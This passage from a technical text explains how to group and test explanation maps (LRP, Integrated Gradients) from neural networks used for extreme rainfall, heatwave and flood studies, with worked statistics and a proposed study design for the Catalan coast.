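A single event is also short enough to test with a physical model. Simulating a three-day storm takes about 1/3,650 of the computation of a 30-year projection. If an emulator's map of a flood highlights humidity off the coast, researchers can reduce the humidity there in both the emulator and the regional model it imitates. If rainfall then drops by 40 mm in the emulator and only 5 mm in the regional model, the map described the emulator correctly, but the emulator has learned to depend far too much on that humidity.

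## Explaining many extreme events and grouping the results

A researcher can compute a map for every extreme day in a record and then look for what the maps have in common. This helps because the map of one flood may be unrepresentative, and each flood has little effect on a map averaged over 30 years. It also removes the temptation to show only famous or convenient cases, but it leaves hundreds of maps to summarise.

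### Averaging only the extreme days

The simplest summary is a composite:

1. Choose a threshold, such as the 98th percentile of daily rainfall at one place.
2. Compute the explanation map of every day above it, with the same method and baseline.
3. Average these maps, and average the maps of the other days separately.
4. Compare the two averages.

A mechanism that acts on all the extreme days appears at full strength in a map averaged over only those days, however rare they are, because ordinary days no longer dilute it.

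Frances Davenport and Noah Diffenbaugh published composites of this kind in 2021 for heavy rain in the US Midwest. Their network received daily maps of sea-level pressure and of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, for 1981 to 2019. It classified each day's weather pattern as typical of extreme rain or not. They defined extreme rain as a regional average above the 95th percentile, and the network correctly classified 91% of these days.

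They used LRP to explain the network's output for each day and averaged the maps by class. For the extreme class, relevance was highest over the Midwest, although the training labels did not indicate where the rain had fallen. The composite for the other class had no clear pattern. The averaged weather maps for the extreme class showed low surface pressure over the Midwest, consistent with moist air flowing from the Gulf of Mexico.

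However, only about 650 of the 2,300 days in the extreme class (28%) had extreme rain. The composite therefore shows the pattern that the network associates with extreme rain, which also occurs on many days with less rain. A composite of only the 650 wettest days might look different.

Davenport and Diffenbaugh also showed maps of three single days chosen by a fixed rule: the extreme days to which the network gave the highest and lowest probabilities, and an ordinary day to which it gave the lowest. The worst miss was 3 October 2007, when much of the region was unusually hot and dry and heavy rain fell only in the north. This rule guarantees that readers see a failure as well as a success.

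The classes also helped explain why extreme rain had become more common. The number of days with the extreme pattern did not change significantly between 1981 and 2019, but the average rain on those days rose by about 0.02 mm per day each year. More moisture also flowed into the region on those days. The explanation maps could not have shown the increase in moisture because the network received no humidity data. The researchers found it by averaging separate wind and humidity fields over the same days.

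### Grouping by confidence or by period

A researcher can also group days by how confident the network was. In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) used global sea surface temperatures to predict whether the temperature near Seattle would be above or below normal three months later. The network was right for 62% of the test months, and for 82% of the tenth in which it was most confident. The average map of 63 confident, correct predictions highlighted the tropical Pacific, where El Niño occurs. Yet one of the two single maps they showed highlighted a small area further north in the eastern Pacific, a second source of predictability that the average map did not show.

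Mayer and Barnes (2021), in *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, took a similar approach to forecasts of North Atlantic circulation three weeks ahead. Their input was heat radiation escaping from the tropics, which indicates cloud. Some relevance maps highlighted the cloud pattern of phases 3 and 4 of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, and others that of phases 7 and 8. These pairs of phases lie on opposite sides of the cycle, so a single average would have blurred the two patterns.

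In *XAI4Extremes*, Wei, Bora and colleagues (2025) grouped maps by period to ask whether the precursors of heatwaves are changing. They trained a network to predict whether a dry-season heatwave would begin in Indochina, using 23 weather variables from the previous seven days. The data contained 120 heatwaves and 600 other cases from 1959 to 2022. They computed Integrated Gradients (IG) maps for the heatwaves the network had classified correctly and averaged them within five periods of about 13 years each. The relevance of air temperature at 11 to 12 km rose over time. Warm air at that height can suppress cloud, which lets more sunshine heat the ground. Wei and colleagues suggest the trend may be a fingerprint of climate change.

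They call these results preliminary, and the groups are very small. The network's detection rates imply that it detected 62 of the 120 heatwaves, between 9 and 16 in each period. The standard error of the difference between the means of a group of 9 and a group of 16 is 0.42 times the standard deviation of the individual maps. A change between periods would therefore need to be about 0.8 standard deviations to stand out clearly from the noise.

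The last period is the test period, and the group sizes suggest that the first three are the training data. If the maps look different for heatwaves the network was not trained on, that difference would also appear as a trend over time.

The trend may also be due to warming alone, because IG contributions grow with the inputs even if the network's response stays the same. Temperature near the ground also rose but did not gain relevance, which is evidence against this explanation unless the network makes little use of that variable. Maps of ordinary days from the same periods would help settle the question. If the relevance of the upper air rose equally on those days, the trend would reflect general warming and not a change in how heatwaves begin.

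### Matching each map to a storm

The Norwegian study by Guillaume-Castel and colleagues compares each map with the tracked storms of its own day. The network received wind at about 1.5 km and sea-level pressure on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each 117 km wide. The researchers explained the predictions for all 840 days of heavy rain, made on the day itself and on each of the six days before. This gave 5,880 maps, including those for predictions in which the network gave heavy rain a low probability. For each map, they then proceeded as follows:

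1. Divide the LRP values by the sum of all positive values, so that the positive ones add up to 100%.
2. Keep the cells with more than 0.1% each, about 16 times what a cell would have if relevance were spread evenly, and join neighbouring cells into patches.
3. Mark the centres of all low-pressure systems on that day, using a separate dataset of tracked lows.
4. Link a patch to a low if any of its cells lies within 500 km of the centre.
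5. Split patches that touch several lows, and merge parts that belong to the same low.
6. Discard patches with less than 10% of the relevance, and assign the map to the low with the strongest remaining patch. If no remaining patch is near a low, the map counts as unmatched.

| Days between prediction and rain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps matched to a low | 93% | 86% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

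The researchers expected this decline because many of the storms that bring heavy rain to Norway form only a few days earlier. They traced the lows in the same-day maps back in time and found that the number that already existed fell at a broadly similar rate. The matched lows were also further upstream in predictions made earlier. On the day of the rain, about 650 were in the European sector, mostly just off Norway. One or two days before, up to 450 were in the eastern Atlantic. Very few were in the Pacific, Asia or the tropics.

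The matched lows were also deeper than usual, with a median central pressure of 969 hPa, compared with 997 hPa for all tracked lows. Lows below 940 hPa were matched more than half of the time they were present, and those between 960 and 970 hPa about 18% of the time.

Finally, the researchers shifted and rotated the maps so that every matched low was at the centre and moving in the same direction, then averaged them. Pressure was most relevant at the centre of the low, and wind was most relevant about 500 km away, mostly ahead and to the right of the storm's path, where winds are often strongest.

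### How many matches chance would give

A match rate has to be compared with how often a map unrelated to the storms would match one. The tracking dataset has about 17 lows a day in the maps' area of about 224 million km². Circles with a radius of 500 km around 17 randomly placed centres would cover about 6% of that area, so a randomly chosen cell would match about 6% of the time.

A patch is more likely to match because only one of its cells has to be close enough. If a patch is a circle with a radius of 500 km, its centre can be up to 1,000 km from the low, and the chance rises to about 21%. With two such patches, the chance that at least one matches is 38%. Lows are also more frequent along the storm tracks. If they are three times as dense there as elsewhere, a single patch would match about half the time.

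The same-day rate of 93% is well above all these figures. The rates of 30% to 37% four or more days ahead are not well above them, so they are weak evidence that the network uses cyclones at that range. The network's low skill at longer range is another reason for doubt. On a scale where constant guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect forecast scores 1, it scored 0.60 on the day, 0.15 three days ahead and 0.11 six days ahead. The lack of matches in the Pacific and Asia shows that the patches are not scattered at random, but a network that always relied on the North Atlantic would also lack matches there.

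Even the 93% needs a stricter comparison. When heavy rain falls in Western Norway, a low is nearly always nearby, so a map that highlighted the Norwegian Sea every day would match most of the time. A researcher could measure this by comparing each map with the lows on the same date in many other years. That would keep the patches' size and position and the usual storm tracks, but remove the link to the actual storm.

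LRP itself may favour deep lows, because its values depend on the size of the inputs and a deep low is one of the largest departures from normal pressure on the map. Relevance could therefore be high there even in a poorly trained network. Repeating the matching with the network's weights scrambled would show how much of the match rate comes from the method. The pressure comparison has a similar weakness, because "all lows" includes weak summer lows and lows on dry days. Comparing the matched lows with unmatched ones in the same area on the same days would be fairer.

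The study also produced maps only for days with heavy rain. If maps of dry days matched cyclones just as often, the matches would show that the network responds to cyclones but not that it distinguishes the ones that bring heavy rain. Maps of false alarms would be particularly useful because they would show which cyclones the network wrongly associates with heavy rain.

The 840 events include those from the training years, 1979 to 2008, and the years used to tune the network. Only about 146 fall in the test years, 2017 to 2024. If 80% of those matched and 96% of the others did, the overall rate would still be 93%. Reporting the test years separately would show whether the rate is lower there.

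### Letting the maps form their own groups

Composites and storm matching both require the researcher to decide in advance what the extreme days have in common. Clustering algorithms group the maps by their similarity instead, which can reveal a strategy that nobody was looking for. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a procedure of this kind for image classifiers, called Spectral Relevance Analysis:

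1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of interest, such as all pictures of horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the calculation and reduces noise.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from this calculation to see how many groups stand apart, and inspect examples from each.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as points in a network of similarities. Let $w_{ab}$ be the similarity of maps $a$ and $b$, let $W$ be the table of all these values, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with each map's total similarity to the others. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

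$$L = D - W$$

If the maps fall into $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. In real data the groups are weakly connected, so these eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the number of eigenvalues before a jump to larger values suggests how many groups there are.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. For horses, the procedure found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it relied on a source tag, a line of text near the edge of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The classifier was highly accurate on the test pictures because the tags were in those too.

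They then tested this by editing the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly weakened its classification as a horse, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Clustering also revealed a flaw in a second classifier, a deep neural network, that the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 types of object. The network partly identified aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of the pictures to make them square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky.

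### Clustering maps of weather

Unlike a source tag in the corner of an image, a storm can be anywhere on a map. If two maps each have one bright patch and the patches do not overlap, a cell-by-cell comparison gives the same difference whether the patches are 600 or 6,000 km apart. Clustering raw maps may therefore group storms by position, even if the network uses them all in the same way. To avoid this, researchers can centre each map on its storm before clustering, as in the Norwegian composites, or reduce each map to a few numbers that do not depend on the storm's exact position.

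Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, used the second approach. For each of 1,077 river catchments, they trained ten networks to predict the day's river flow from the previous 180 days of rain, temperature and day length. They kept the 977 catchments where the networks predicted well and used IG to explain each year's highest flow, 53,968 floods in all. Averaging the explanations from the ten networks reduced the effect of random differences in training.

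They then added up the contributions of each variable over the last seven days and over the days before that, which gave six numbers per flood. They divided each number by the sum of the six absolute values, which kept the signs and stopped large floods from dominating. They grouped the floods with the K-means algorithm, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each flood to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its floods, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

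To choose the number of groups, they tried two to eight and calculated the silhouette coefficient for each flood:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the flood's average distance to the other floods in its group, and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Values near 1 mean that the flood clearly belongs to its group, and values near 0 that it lies on the border. Three groups worked best:

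| Group | Share of floods | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rain | 49.9% | Rain in the last seven days |
| Earlier rain | 34.6% | Rain before that, which had soaked the soil |
| Snowmelt | 15.5% | Temperature in the last seven days |

The groups make sense geographically, with snowmelt floods mainly in northern Europe and the Alps, although the clustering had no information about location. Over 70 years, the share of floods from snowmelt fell and the share from recent rain rose, as expected in a warming climate. The result also held when the researchers used only explanations of floods outside the networks' training data.

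Jiang and colleagues warn that many floods have several causes and lie close to a border between groups. A flood with 45% of its contributions from recent rain and 40% from earlier rain could fall into a different group from one with the figures reversed, although the two are almost the same. They also note that the three groups show only widespread patterns, so the method is unlikely to detect a mechanism specific to a few catchments.

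### What grouping costs

Thresholds have a similar effect to borders between groups. In 30 years, about 548 days lie above the 95th percentile and 219 above the 98th. If a mechanism acts only above the 98th percentile, it affects 40% of the days in a composite that starts at the 95th. A higher threshold makes the days more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the maps are noisier. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues chose the 95th percentile as a compromise, because the network also needed enough examples to learn from.

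The groups may also be unrelated to the mechanism. Suppose a researcher divides heavy-rain days into autumn storms and summer thunderstorms, and humidity off the coast has a value of 0.8 on 40% of the days in each group and 0.1 on the rest. Both composites then show 0.38, so the researcher would conclude that the network uses humidity moderately in both seasons, when it relies on humidity heavily on some days and hardly at all on others. The standard deviation within each group, 0.34, would reveal this variation, so it is worth publishing with every composite.

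Clustering could find such a split, but only if most of the variation between maps comes from the mechanism. If most of it comes from the position of the storm, the algorithm will group by position and spread the days with high humidity over all the groups.

### A design for a 30-year record

Suppose a network downscales daily rainfall for part of the Catalan coast, and a researcher wants to know whether it handles extreme days differently from ordinary rainy days. Thirty years of data contain 10,957 days, and 219 of them exceed the 98th percentile of observed rain. Some of these days belong to the same storm, so keeping only the wettest day of each storm might leave 180 separate events. Because the researcher uses observed rain to select the events, the sample includes those the network missed.

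With an ordinary split, most of these events would fall in the training years. The researcher can instead divide the record into five blocks of six years, train five networks that each leave out one block, and map each event with the network that was not trained on it. Because the maps then come from five networks, the researcher should check that all five give similar average maps for the same days.

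For comparison, the researcher picks four days of moderate rain for each event, from the same month in other years of the same block, for a total of 720 ordinary days. They then compute gradient maps for all 900 days to show any change in the network's response. IG maps of the same days can show where the extra predicted rain came from.

For each input $i$, the researcher then calculates the mean and the standard deviation over the extreme days ($\bar{E}_i$ and $s_{E,i}$) and over the ordinary days ($\bar{O}_i$ and $s_{O,i}$), and compares them:

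$$t_i = \frac{\bar{E}_i - \bar{O}_i}{\sqrt{s_{E,i}^2 / n_E + s_{O,i}^2 / n_O}}$$

Suppose one extra gram of humidity per kilogram of air off the coast raises the predicted rain by an average of 5 mm on extreme days and 3.5 mm on ordinary days, with standard deviations of 3 and 2.5 mm. The standard error of the difference is 0.24 mm, and $t$ is about 6.2.

With thousands of inputs, some will have large values of $t$ by accident. If the network has 5,000 inputs, about 250 would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level even if nothing differed. A resampling test can take account of this:

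1. In each set of one extreme and four ordinary days, choose one of the five days at random and label it "extreme".
2. Recalculate $t$ for all inputs and write down the largest absolute value on the map.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Treat an input as different only if its real $t$ exceeds 95% of these largest values.

The procedure gives the probability of a difference this large as $(1 + b)/1{,}000$, where $b$ is the number of shuffles whose largest value was at least as high as in the real data. It assumes that the days within a set are interchangeable if rainfall makes no difference, so they must come from the same month.

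If the spread among the extreme days is large, clustering may show why, at a price in precision. With equal groups, the smallest difference between two groups that would stand out, at about two standard errors, grows as follows:

| Number of groups | Events in each | Smallest clear difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 22 or 23 | 0.60 |

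To check that the groups are real, the researcher can cluster the odd and even years separately. If the two sets of groups differ, the number of clusters is probably too high.

The last step tests whether the highlighted inputs matter to the network's predictions. The researcher chooses the inputs from the maps of half of the events and tests them on the other half, so that the same noise cannot affect both the choice and the test. As with the source tags, the test should work in both directions. The researcher replaces the highlighted humidity on an extreme day with the values from a matched ordinary day and measures how much the predicted rainfall decreases. The researcher then inserts the extreme day's humidity into the ordinary day and measures how much the predicted rainfall increases. Blending the values at the edges of the replaced area avoids sharp jumps that could not occur in real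 weather.

These changes need a control, because altering almost any input will change the prediction a little. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) showed how much a control can matter in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, where they altered the weights of climate networks. In 20 network components, they compared scaling a typical group of weights by 0.9 with random changes of the same size, and scaling had the larger effect in only nine. For the rainfall network, the control would be the same change in humidity over an equally large area elsewhere on the map. If changing the highlighted area lowers the predicted rain by 12 mm on average and changing the control areas lowers it by 3 mm, the network depends on the highlighted area much more than on the others. If both lower it by 3 mm, the highlighted area has no special influence.
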